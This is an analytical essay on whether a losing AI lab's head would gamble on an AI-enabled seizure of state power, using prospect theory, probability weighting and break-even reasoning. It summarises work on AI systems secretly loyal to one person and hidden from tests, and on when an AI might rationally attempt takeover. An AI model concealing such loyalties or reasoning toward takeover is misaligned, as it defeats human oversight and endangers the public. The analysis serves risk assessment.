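# Would the head of a losing AI lab gamble on seizing power? Prospect theory, probability weighting and gambling for resurrection

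## The question and the argument

Frontier AI labs are the handful of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and a few people control them. Some researchers worry that one of those people could use their company's systems to take over a state. One of the best-known findings in the psychology and economics of risk is that a person who faces a sure loss will often take a gamble they would otherwise refuse. This raises the question of whether the head of a lab that is losing the AI race would be tempted by a long-shot attempt to seize power that the head of the winning lab would turn down.

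A *lab head* is the person who controls an AI lab. A *front-runner* is a lab, or its head, that is ahead in the race and expects to stay there. A *trailing lab* is behind and expects to lose, while an *overtaken lab* is still at or near the front but expects to lose its place soon. Both are losing, though running one may feel quite different from running the other. A *seizure* is an unlawful attempt by a lab head to take control of a state, or of AI powerful enough to rule one. Lobbying hard or rushing out a half-tested product can also be a gamble on a comeback, but neither is a seizure.

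### What a seizure would be

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case that a seizure is possible. They define an AI-enabled coup as one that a very small group, or even one person, stages with the help of advanced AI. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, so a seizure by a lab head is one kind of AI-enabled coup.

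Their argument starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Advanced AI could weaken that check in three ways. AI systems that replace soldiers or staff might obey a single person. They might appear to serve the public while secretly serving someone else. Or a few people might keep the best AI for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to themselves, so that nobody could match them. All three would require AI far more capable than what existed when the report came out in April 2025, and the first two would also require governments and armies to hand real work over to AI. *AI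 Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the systems that companies run internally, makes a similar case and adds that governments can see little of those systems, so a plot could move quickly before anyone outside noticed.

A lab head would still have a harder job than a president. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson acknowledges this and calls the corporate version "more of a speculative idea" because it has so little historical precedent. Rich American companies have occasionally helped to arrange coups in very poor countries, but Davidson knew of no arms maker that had used its own weapons to stage one. Arms makers lack soldiers, and several of them would have to collude. Davidson expects autonomous weapons to reduce the first obstacle and a concentrated AI market to reduce the second, but others would remain. A company would have to hide its systems' loyalty, perhaps for years,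 from tests that nobody has invented yet, whereas a head of state can argue openly that military AI should obey its commander-in-chief. Armies also use many different systems and take security seriously, and Davidson thinks it may be too hard for one company to control them all.

### Expected value and attitudes to risk

To compare gambles, economists start with *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of $1,000 and a 90% chance of nothing has an expected value of $100. This is the average payout over many draws, though no single ticket pays that amount.

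People differ in how they value a gamble compared with its average payoff. Someone who values the ticket exactly as much as $100 in cash is *risk neutral*. Someone who would rather have the $100, or would even take $80 instead of the ticket, is *risk averse*, and someone who would rather have the ticket is *risk seeking*. The same terms apply to losses. Given a choice between a certain loss of $100 and a 10% chance of losing $1,000, which both cost $100 on average, a risk-averse person accepts the certain loss and a risk-seeking person takes the gamble.

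One common reason people avoid risk is that money matters less the more of it they have. A second million changes a life less than the first did, so it makes little sense to stake the first on an even chance of doubling or losing it. But risk aversion and risk seeking describe choices better than they describe people. Many people buy insurance to avoid a risk and also buy lottery tickets to take one, and they pay more than the average return for both. The argument about losing lab heads therefore depends on their situation changing how they choose, and they need not be reckless by temperament.

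### The break-even probability

Three values are enough to describe a lab head's choice. Let S be the value of not attempting a seizure and living with however the race turns out, F the value of attempting one and failing, and V the value of succeeding. Assume that success is better than staying put and that failure is worse. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of an attempt is

pV + (1 − p)F.

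An attempt beats staying put when this sum is greater than S. Subtracting F from both sides leaves p(V − F) > S − F, and dividing by V − F gives the rule:

p > (S − F)/(V − F).

The fraction on the right is the *break-even probability*. Its numerator is what the lab head would lose by failing, and its denominator is the difference in value between success and failure. A risk-neutral lab head attempts a seizure when the chance of success is above this fraction. A risk-averse one needs a higher chance, and a risk-seeking one will accept a lower one.

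Losing the race lowers S. Suppose that failure is worth 0 and success 100, and that staying put is worth 60 to the front-runner but 30 to the head of a losing lab. The front-runner then breaks even at a 60% chance of success and the head of the losing lab at 30%. If each had a 40% chance, only the head of the losing lab should try. Losing therefore makes an attempt more attractive even to someone with no psychological bias.

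How much cheaper depends on the other two values:

| Case | F | V | Break-even, front-runner (S = 60) | Break-even, losing lab head (S = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | 100 | 60% | 30% |
| Failure is much worse | −100 | 100 | 80% | 65% |
| The prize is much larger | 0 | 1,000 | 6% | 3% |

Harsher consequences for failure raise the chance of success that both lab heads would need before trying to seize power, and narrow the gap between their thresholds from 30 percentage points to 15. An enormous prize lowers both thresholds. Someone who values ruling a state that highly does not need to be losing to be tempted, since even the front-runner would accept a 6% chance of success.

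Under this rule, the front-runner could also be the more dangerous of the two, because a front-runner presumably has better AI and so better odds. If the front-runner's chance of success is 70% and the losing lab head's is 5%, then in the starting case the front-runner attempts to seize power and the losing lab head doesn't, even though the losing lab head would attempt it at lower odds than the front-runner would.

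The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) uses the same structure in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* to examine when it would be rational for an AI system to try to take over the world. His factors include the value of the best alternative to takeover, the value of success, the dislike of failure and the chance of success. He adds *inhibition*, which is how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do along the way. For a human being, that covers conscience, loyalty to colleagues and horror of violence. The formula subtracts inhibition from the value of success. If the losing lab head's inhibition is 50 points, success is worth only 50 and the break-even probability doubles, from 30% to 60%. If it is more than 70 points, no odds are good enough, because even certain success would be worse than losing the race quietly.

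Carlsmith also points out that an agent has to consider a takeover plan before it can choose one. For example, someone sent out for coffee does not consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it. Most lab heads may never compare S with anything, and the formula doesn't cover how someone comes to consider seizing power seriously.

In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett objected that seizing power unlawfully has drawbacks, which an agent must weigh against what it could get through compromise. Barnett was also writing about AI systems, but his objection is relevant to S for a lab head. A company that loses the race might be sold, merge or stay profitable in second place, and the more of these options there are, the less S falls.

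### The argument in five premises

The rule by itself implies only that, other things equal, a losing lab head needs a smaller chance of success to break even. The psychological argument goes further, implying that ordinary human judgment might lead a losing lab head to attempt a seizure even when the odds are below break-even. The steps of that argument are listed below, with the sections that test each one.

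1. A losing lab head sees the likely outcome of the race as a loss. (*Losses, gains and the point they are measured from*)
2. People who face losses seek risk. (*Losses, gains and the point they are measured from*)
3. People give small chances more weight than the odds warrant. (*How people weigh small chances*)
4. What holds for lawful risks, such as bets and business decisions, holds for a seizure as well. (*Risk-taking by people who are behind in a contest*, *Companies and banks in trouble* and *Political leaders about to lose power*)
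5. A seizure is open to a losing lab head, with at least a small chance of success. (*What the head of a losing AI lab could do*)

Therefore a losing lab head would attempt a seizure that a front-runner, offered the same odds, would decline.

Premises 1 and 2 distinguish a losing lab head from a front-runner. Premise 3 doesn't obviously do so, because a front-runner would presumably inflate the same small chance. It helps explain why anyone would find a long shot attractive, but it needs the first two premises to explain why a losing lab head would find it more attractive than a front-runner would. Premise 4 is the hardest to accept, because most gambles people take in experiments or in business cannot end in prison or death, and few require betraying one's colleagues and country.

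The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. They describe how people behave on average, but the conclusion is about a handful of unusual individuals, any of whom could be far from the average in either direction, so "would attempt" should read "would be more likely to attempt".

Someone who rejects the psychology can drop premises 1 to 3 and still hold a version of the view that relies only on a low S. *Gambling for resurrection* develops that version, and *One seizure valued by a front-runner and by a losing lab head* works through both versions with numbers.

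### Who has argued for it, and who against

Very little writing deals with lab heads specifically, and even less with losing ones. Hadshar, one of the three Forethought authors, also wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing a career. She counts a few dozen people who work on AI-enabled concentration of power, and fewer who do so full time. The nearest thing to the claim at issue is a sentence in her guide, where she writes that a struggle over who ends up with concentrated power might make powerful actors "more willing to make risky bets" so as not to lose out. She is writing about powerful actors in general, and she offers no evidence for the claim.

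She also remarks that if everyone believes that everyone else is trying to consolidate power, some may try to seize it first, and this point may matter more. In terms of the rule, S falls sharply for anyone who expects a rival to end up in charge of everything, because not making an attempt then means living under that rival. A chief executive who loses an ordinary market does not face that prospect.

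The most direct treatment of a lab head is the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario that Alex Kastner published in October 2025. The project's team put the probability that a CEO uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over, and described these figures as guesses. The scenario assumes a power-hungry CEO and a company with a commanding lead, on the reasoning that closely matched rivals would make it harder for any one group to act alone. The CEO acts because he fears the government will push him aside. A short scenario in the Forethought report is similar, with a CEO who has outgrown every competitor and strikes when the government tries to break up the company. Both CEOs have something to lose, which loosely fits premise 1, but both have won the race, and the threat comes from the government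 rather than a competitor.

Davidson and his co-authors think the risk is serious with several comparable companies, though significantly higher with one. They also suspect that many of the people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if an easy chance came up. That fits poorly with the argument about losing, because the losing lab head in premises 1 to 3 accepts bad odds.

At least one lab head has raised the general worry himself. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted. Fortune (2026) reported that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in the industry, "almost by accident". He did not single out companies that are behind. Davidson does not think that anyone at the leading companies is explicitly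 planning a coup, according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

None of these writers argues that the head of a losing lab is more dangerous than the head of a winning one. They are also not fully independent of each other, because Kastner drew heavily on the Forethought report and thanked all three of its authors for feedback.

The clearest argument on the other side came from Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, when he interviewed Davidson. Suppose a lab head is 95% sure that the company's AI is loyal and has no hidden aims, which leaves a 5% chance that a coup would hand power to the AI. Filan said that lab heads seem to have fairly comfortable lives, and asked why they would take that risk. Davidson answered that a company that has decided to release a system has already accepted some risk of this kind, and that making the system loyal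 to its owner need not add much. Filan replied that a plotter would add risk by having to spread the system further and faster than planned. Davidson agreed, though he expected companies to spread their systems widely anyway.

Davidson did not respond to the remark about comfortable lives, which is the more damaging one under the rule because it implies that S is high. S may stay high even for a lab head who loses, since a rich founder whose company comes second is still rich. Whether second place feels like a loss depends on what the founder compares it with.

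## Losses, gains and the point they are measured from

Under the break-even rule, a lab head's choice depends only on how good each outcome is. A founder with $2 billion would make the same choice whether the fortune was $1 billion or $6 billion last year. In *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) argued instead that people judge an outcome by how it differs from a *reference point*, the outcome they treat as neutral. Anything better counts as a gain and anything worse as a loss. On this view, the founder who used to have $6 billion sees $2 billion as a loss, and may accept a gamble that the founder who used to have $1 billion would turn down.

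### The value function

Kahneman and Tversky describe how gains and losses feel with a curve called the *value function*. The curve is concave for gains and convex for losses, meaning that each further dollar gained or lost feels a little less significant than the one before. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called *loss aversion*, so losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases.

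Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the curve. They had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money, and the typical student's choices fit this formula:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve flatten in both directions, and the 2.25 is the strength of loss aversion.

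Suppose someone must either lose $50 for certain or take an even chance of losing $100 or nothing. Both options lose $50 on average. By the formula, the sure loss has a value of −70.4. Losing $100 has a value of −129.5, so an even chance of it has a value of −64.7, and the gamble hurts less. This is because the second $50 of the loss hurts less than the first, so it is worth risking the second for a chance to escape the first. For gains, the same curvature means the second $50 adds less value than the first, so people prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100.

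The pull towards gambling in this example is weak. A risk-neutral person would need a 50% chance of escaping the loss, and this person needs about 46%. Loss aversion contributes nothing, because the 2.25 multiplies both options and cancels out. In prospect theory, the curvature of the value function makes people gamble to avoid losses, though loss aversion is easily mistaken for the cause.

The students' actual choices favored gambling somewhat more strongly. The median student treated an even chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $42, and a 90% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $155, although that gamble loses $180 on average. Part of this comes from how people weigh probabilities, which the next section covers. Tversky and Kahneman paid the students a flat fee whatever they answered, but report that experiments with real payoffs had given much the same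 results.

Loss aversion matters when a gamble could end in either a gain or a loss. An even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 earns $25 on average, but the person refuses it because the possible gain adds 41.1 to its subjective value and the possible loss subtracts 64.7. In the experiment, the median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they could otherwise win at least $202. A front-runner who already thinks of first place as their own is in this position. A failed seizure would cost them the lead, and that loss counts for about twice as much as a gain of the same size.

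### What a lab head might measure from

All of this depends on where zero is. Suppose that a lab was worth $100 billion last year and will be worth $150 billion once it has settled into second place. Its head could measure that outcome from at least four points:

| Reference point | Example | How $150 billion feels |
|---|---|---|
| The status quo, or what the head already had | $100 billion | A gain of $50 billion |
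| What the head expected | $300 billion | A loss of $150 billion |
| What the head aspired to | $1,000 billion | A loss of $850 billion |
| A rival's position | $500 billion | A loss of $350 billion |

Premise 1, that a losing lab head sees the likely outcome as a loss, is false in the first row and true in the other three. Kahneman and Tversky measured gains and losses from the status quo, but recognised that people sometimes measure from an expectation or an aspiration instead. Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) later built on that point in *Deal or No Deal*. People in a race compete for rank, so a rival's position is a natural point to measure from. Anyone who measures from it will see being behind as a loss, however rich they become.

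Front-runners can face losses too. The CEO in the AI Futures Project's scenario has a commanding lead but expects the government to push him aside. Measured from his current position, that is a large loss, so prospect theory would predict that he seeks risk.

### Losses that people have not accepted

A reference point can lag behind events. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that someone who "has not made peace with his losses" will often take a gamble he would normally refuse.

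A gambler who has lost $100 by the afternoon can bet another $100 on a coin toss. The odds and the money in his wallet are fixed, but his choice depends on the point from which he measures gains and losses. If he has accepted the loss, he measures from the money he has now, so the bet is an even chance of winning or losing $100, and loss aversion makes him refuse. If he still measures from what he had that morning, refusing means a sure loss of $100, which is worth −129.5 by the formula. Betting means an even chance of losing $200 or nothing, which is worth −119.1, so he takes the bet.

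Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, tested how earlier gains and losses affect later choices. They found a *break-even effect*, in which people who have lost money are especially drawn to gambles that could bring them back to where they started, and a *house-money effect*, in which people who have just won take more risk, as if playing with the casino's money.

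As *Effects of Surrounding Positive and Negative Experiences on Risk Taking* summarises the results, most people took less risk after a loss, and became more willing to gamble only when the gamble held some promise of winning the loss back. Retellings of this break-even effect often leave out that condition. A loss that nothing can reverse should therefore make a lab head more cautious. But if seizing power could restore first place and ordinary business moves no longer could, the seizure is the kind of gamble that the effect favours.

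Later work has found both effects less dependable. Horse-race bettors in *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking* took riskier bets after winning and safer ones after losing. They liked to break even, but that did not necessarily lead them to riskier bets. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separated money won by taking risks from windfalls, such as a fee for showing up. Windfalls consistently made people more tolerant of risk, while the house-money effect, in which winnings from earlier risks do so, was much less common.

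### "Deal or No Deal"

Some of the best evidence on high-stakes choices comes from a television game show. A contestant picks one of 26 briefcases, each holding a different sum, and then opens the others in rounds. After each round, a "banker" offers a sure amount for the contestant's own briefcase. Opening a briefcase with a large sum is bad luck because it rules out that prize and lowers the offers. In the Dutch version, the sums range from one cent to €5 million and average roughly €400,000.

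Post and colleagues studied 151 contestants in three countries between 2002 and 2007. In each round they classed contestants as unlucky, neutral or lucky according to the prizes still in play, and counted how often each group took the banker's offer. They also ran the game in a classroom with 40 students and an average prize of about €40.

| Share of offers accepted | After bad luck | Neutral | After good luck |
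|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| Classroom, small prizes | 3% | 21% | 19% |

Unlucky contestants were the most willing to keep gambling, even though the banker made them relatively generous offers. In the seventh round, a Dutch contestant named Frank opened a briefcase containing €500,000, which cut his average remaining prize from €102,006 to €2,508. Two rounds later he turned down a guaranteed €6,000 to take an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10.

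Unlucky contestants also play for less money, and people may care less about risk when the sums are small. To check this, Post and colleagues repeated the classroom game with another 40 students and prizes ten times as large. These students also stopped in round 6.9 on average, so their choices depended on how the remaining prizes compared with the earlier ones, and little on the size of the prizes.

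Lucky contestants also gambled more than neutral ones, as the house-money effect predicts, and this weakens the contrast between losing and winning lab heads. A front-runner who always expected to win resembles a neutral contestant, but one who is further ahead than they had hoped resembles a lucky one. In the Dutch data, the share of offers that unlucky contestants accepted was 17 percentage points lower than for neutral contestants, but only 11 points lower than for lucky ones.

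Post and colleagues found that a slowly moving reference point best explained these choices. Prospect theory with this reference point correctly predicted 85% of Dutch decisions, against 76% for a standard model in which only final wealth matters. They did not rule out the standard approach, since a sufficiently unusual version of it might fit just as well. Other teams reached different results with other editions of the show; Andersen and colleagues, for example, found no loss aversion among British contestants.

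The worst outcome on the show is also much milder than the worst outcome of a seizure of power. The unluckiest contestant goes home with about as much money as they arrived with, whereas a lab head who fails could go to prison.

### How well the findings hold up

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currency and the amounts. With the countries combined, 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions came out as they had in 1979, though most effects were smaller.

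Premise 2 relies on the *reflection effect*, the switch from playing safe with gains to gambling with losses. It was the least reliable of the six effects tested. Two of the five comparisons that tested it held in every country, but the others held in 84%, 63% and 16% of countries. In the weakest case, people had no clear preference in either version of the question, so Ruggeri and colleagues concluded that there was no preference to reverse. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the switch does not appear in every choice between losses.

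The people in these studies are mostly unlike lab heads. The median age in the replication was 29. Ruggeri and colleagues removed six people who said they were billionaires, because the claim cast doubt on their other answers. The group most like lab heads may be the experienced oil executives in a 1989 study by Wehrung, which Tversky and Kahneman cite. The executives showed the same general pattern as the students, though their gains and losses were hypothetical too.

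Estimates of loss aversion have also fallen since 1992. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, a little below the original 2.25. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two earlier reviews with lower figures. A review of consumers' choices between brands found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, and a review of 17 studies of gambles found 1.31.

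These differences matter mainly for the front-runner, since loss aversion cancels out for someone who faces only losses. A person with a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955 still refuses the even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, but accepts it if the coefficient is 1.31. If the lowest estimate is right, front-runners are less cautious than the argument assumes and differ less from losing lab heads.

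### Three hard cases

A billionaire whose company will come second could still feel a sense of loss. Contestants on the game show had paid nothing, yet they behaved as though they had lost something. This suggests that a lab head could be desperate despite the comfortable life Filan mentions.

But wealth does give a person more to lose. The billionaire may judge the company's rank against what they hoped for, but judge their freedom, fortune and reputation against what they have now. If so, loss aversion would weigh against attempting a seizure, because failure would take all three. In the examples where people seem eager to gamble when facing a loss, they risk only a larger loss of the same kind. A seizure puts at risk many things that the billionaire has not lost and does not expect to lose.

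For a founder who never expected to win, the prediction depends on whether the reference point is an expectation or an aspiration. If it is an expectation, finishing third after expecting to finish third is neutral and finishing second is a gain, so this founder should be about as cautious as a front-runner. If it is an aspiration to win, the same founder has been facing a loss since the company began. If expectations set the reference point, an overtaken lab is more worrying than one that has always trailed, because its head did expect to win. That seems more plausible to me than treating every ambitious founder as permanently facing a loss, but the experiments above do not settle it.

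The third case is a lab head who gets used to second place within months. They then measure gains and losses from second place, so staying there no longer feels like a sure loss, and trying to seize power would endanger a position they now regard as theirs. Any extra willingness to gamble would therefore be concentrated between realising that the race is lost and accepting it.

Nobody has measured how long that period lasts for a lab head. In the game show it could last for several rounds, but a whole game takes far less time than an AI race. A race could also prolong the period if a rival's successes kept renewing the sense of loss. But Davidson noted that a company plotting a coup might have to hide its systems' loyalty for years. A lab head who began plotting in the first months after falling behind would have to remain unreconciled to the loss all that time, or find another reason to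 continue.

### The missing theory of reference points

In each of these cases the prediction changed with the reference point, and prospect theory doesn't specify which reference point a person will use. Tversky and Kahneman conceded in 1992 that "no formal theory of framing is available". Framing is the step in which a person decides what counts as a gain or a loss. Political scientists face the same problem when they try to explain leaders' decisions after the fact. Jack Levy's *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science* (2003) reviews such work and its conceptual and methodological problems.

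If a losing lab head attempts to seize power, an analyst can explain it with prospect theory by saying they were still comparing their position with the success they had hoped for. If they do nothing, the analyst can say they had adapted to losing. Neither outcome is evidence for or against the theory unless someone fixes the reference point independently of the choice.

One response is to specify where the reference point comes from. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin developed a model in which it comes from a person's recent expectations. Under this model, the founder who never expected to win would not experience losing as a loss. This prediction may be wrong, since people plainly can be disappointed by outcomes they saw coming.

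Post and colleagues instead wrote a simple formula for how the reference point might move and estimated it from several hundred decisions. This worked, though the results differed between countries. Dutch contestants' reference points responded mainly to the last two rounds, while those of German and American contestants stayed closer to where they started. If the reference point varies that much within one game show, it is hard to guess for a particular lab head, and there will never be hundreds of seizure decisions to estimate it from.

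An analyst can commit to a reference point beforehand, using what lab heads have told investors, staff and the public about where they expect to finish. Raising money on a promise to be first is reasonable evidence that a lab head expects or aspires to be first. If the argument is right, lab heads who expected to win should take bigger risks soon after a rival overtakes them than they do a year or two later, and bigger risks than the heads of labs that never expected to lead. An analyst could test this prediction using only lawful gambles, such as staking the company on one expensive training run.

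## How people weigh small chances

Premise 3 is that people give small chances more weight than the odds warrant. Prospect theory accounts for this with a *weighting function*, which converts the probability of an outcome into the weight the outcome carries in a decision. That weight applies to how good or bad the outcome feels, which the value function sets.

### The weighting function

Tversky and Kahneman fitted the choices of their 25 students with this formula:

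w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the probability and γ controls the distortion. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values inflate small chances and shrink large ones. The median student's γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which produces these weights:

| Probability | Weight if the outcome is a gain | Weight if the outcome is a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
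| 5% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 25% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| 95% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

The weights are higher than the probabilities up to a little over a third, and lower after that. The function is steepest at its two ends. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the same principle that flattens the value function. People judge a probability by its distance from impossibility and from certainty, and a change matters less the further it is from either. Tversky and Wakker (1995) explain in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* that people give less weight to a rise from 20% to 25% than to a rise from 0% to 5% or from 95% to 100%. With the 1992 figures for gains, the rise from 20% adds 3 points of weight, the rise from zero adds 13, and the rise to certainty adds 21.

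This matters for the claim that AI could make a corporate coup possible for the first time. If AI raised a lab head's chance of success from zero to 5%, that would affect the decision more than four times as much as a rise from 20% to 25%.

Overweighting a chance is different from overestimating it. The students saw the exact odds and the gamble's expected value on a screen, and still acted as if small chances were larger. A lab head could make both errors, first mistaking a 2% chance for a 5% one and then treating the 5% as if it were 13%.

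### The fourfold pattern

Each student came to three one-hour sessions, several days apart. The computer showed each gamble with seven sure amounts, and a second, finer list then narrowed down the sum at which the student switched between them. Tversky and Wakker picked out four of the median results to show the pattern:

| Chance | Of winning $100 | Of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Worth $14, though it wins $5 on average (risk seeking) | Worth −$8, though it loses $5 on average (risk averse) |
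| 95% | Worth $78, though it wins $95 on average (risk averse) | Worth −$84, though it loses $95 on average (risk seeking) |

People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. This *fourfold pattern* helps explain how one person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern.

The −$84 means that a person will pay at most $84 to get rid of a gamble that loses $95 on average. If the price is $90, they refuse and gamble, which loses $5 more on average, because paying would mean giving up the 5% chance of losing nothing. The formula gives the likely loss a weight of 85%, which leaves 15% for the chance of losing nothing, three times its real probability. For the head of a lab that is almost certain to lose, selling the company while it still fetches a good price is a little like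 paying the $90.

Curvature in the value function contributes little to this result. With curvature alone, the person would be willing to pay about $94, whereas probability weighting alone lowers that to $85. When the chance of losing the $100 is 50%, curvature and weighting contribute about equally.

The students' answers were noisy. When they valued the same gamble in two sessions, their answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman also found no general trait of liking or disliking risk. If anything, students who were more cautious about gains were slightly more willing to gamble over losses. A lab head's caution while the company was winning is therefore weak evidence of caution once it is losing.

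### The same long shot for a front-runner

A front-runner overweights a long shot about as much as a losing lab head does, so the −$84 does not show that losing causes the overweighting. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of seizing power. For the front-runner, success is an unlikely gain, with a weight of 13.2%. If the losing lab head measures from first place and success would just undo the loss, then success is an escape from a likely loss, with a weight of 15.0%. Both weights are close to three times the true chance, and they differ by less than two percentage points.

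Later evidence supports treating gains and losses alike here. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The average score was 0.68 on a scale where 1 means a person responds fully to differences in probability. They estimated a 99.2% chance that a future study would also find a score below 1. The height of the weighting function, which shows whether people are generally optimistic or pessimistic about a gamble, did not differ between gains and losses.

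Probability weighting can even remove the difference between the front-runner's choice and the losing lab head's. In the earlier example with an enormous prize, the front-runner broke even at a 6% chance of success and the losing lab head at 3%. If the true chance is 5%, only the losing lab head should make an attempt. But if both treat that 5% as 13.2% and are otherwise risk neutral, both make an attempt.

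At moderate odds, the effect is reversed. In the starting case, where the thresholds were 60% and 30%, the same weighting raises the front-runner's threshold to about 79% and lowers the losing lab head's to about 27%. Here the weighting widens the gap, but the gap exists because losing lowers S, the value of staying put. Two people with the same S would have the same threshold however strongly they distorted the odds.

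People also give extra weight to an outcome they are certain to get. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones share index. In one problem, 68% preferred a guaranteed $25,000 to a bet that could pay $25,000, $75,000 or nothing. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the $25,000 that both options paid in one range of market outcomes, so that neither option was certain, and 77% chose the one that might pay $75,000. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, removing a payoff common to both options should not change anyone's preference.

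A front-runner who regards first place as guaranteed is like a money manager offered the certain $25,000. Once the chance of keeping first place drops to 95%, its weight in the decision falls to 79%, which makes a riskier course with a larger prize more attractive by comparison. This could matter for an overtaken lab in the first weeks after a rival's success, when its head has lost only the certainty of winning.

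*Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* (2016) raises a more serious problem for the argument. Harrison and Swarthout had 177 undergraduates and 94 business students each make 100 choices between lotteries, with real prizes of up to $750 for the business students. In some choices, the students first received money and then faced possible losses from it. Most of them ignored this framing and considered only what they would take home. The model that best described their choices had probability weighting but no reference point. If lab heads are like these students, premise 3 is true, but premises 1 and 2, which distinguish a losing lab head from a front-runner, are doubtful.

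However, the students were mostly losing money that the experimenters had just given them. Harrison and Swarthout found more support for prospect theory when the students had earned the money first, and a lab head's lost lead is more like earned money. DeKay (2026) found in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that people chose differently depending on whether the same options were described as gains or losses, even when neither description left anything out.

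### Tiny chances and unknown odds

Tversky and Kahneman offered their formula as a good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They warned that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". The median student in their study valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its average return, but a 1% chance of $400 at only $12, three times its average return.

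A lab head's chance of seizing a state could easily be below 5%, and people may either overweight or neglect a chance that small. Someone who overweights a 1% chance may be tempted by it, while someone who neglects it will never consider the plan. The theory does not determine which will happen. A person who has spent months imagining the attempt seems more likely to overweight the chance than one who has never thought about it, but that is a guess.

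How people learn the odds also matters. In most of the experiments above, the researchers told people the probabilities. In others, people had to discover them by trying a gamble repeatedly and watching what it paid. Imai and colleagues excluded these studies from their analysis, but note that many of them found the opposite distortion, with too little weight on rare outcomes. Small samples are part of the reason. If a gamble has a 5% chance of success, someone who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed.

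Nobody learns the odds of seizing power by repeated trial. A lab head has never seen a company overthrow a government, and that experience should encourage them to neglect the possibility. But an adviser could describe the odds to them, or an AI system could analyse a particular plan and put its chance of success at 5%. If the experiments carry over, a lab head who receives such a number is more likely to overweight the chance than one who relies on experience.

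Even that number would only be an estimate. Tversky and Wakker distinguish decisions under *risk*, where people know the probabilities, from decisions under *uncertainty*, where they don't, and a seizure involves uncertainty. The economist Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961 that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with an unknown mixture. This dislike of unknown odds should discourage a seizure, but it may discourage the front-runner at least as much as the losing lab head, since neither knows the odds.

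But people will sometimes accept vague odds on a subject they know well. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments by Heath and Tversky in which people preferred betting on events in their area of competence to betting on a matched game of chance, even though only the game had clear odds. Lab heads know a great deal about their own AI systems, so an attempt that relies on those systems could feel to them like a bet within their competence. They know much less about how soldiers, courts and crowds would respond. Their decision could depend as much on whether they focus on the AI systems or on these responses as on the odds themselves.

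### Large stakes

Most experiments involve small sums. The best-known exception is a study by Kachelmeier and Shehata, which Tversky and Kahneman describe. Master's students at Beijing University stated the lowest price at which they would sell various chances to win money. In the high-stakes condition, they earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even then, their average price for a 5% chance of winning was three times its expected value. Raising the stakes made the students slightly less risk-seeking but did not eliminate the overweighting of small chances.

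This is good evidence that overweighting is not just carelessness about small sums. But people tend to ask more for something they are selling than they would accept in a series of choices, so the prices may overstate how much the students wanted the gambles. The students also could not lose anything, so the study doesn't show how people weigh a small chance of triumph against a large chance of ruin.

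*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022) confirmed the fourfold pattern in the prices people would pay for lotteries. It also found that changing the stakes at the same probability could change how much risk people wanted, and even whether they sought or avoided it. Applying a weight measured on $100 gambles to control of a country is therefore a very long extrapolation.

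### Preference or mistake

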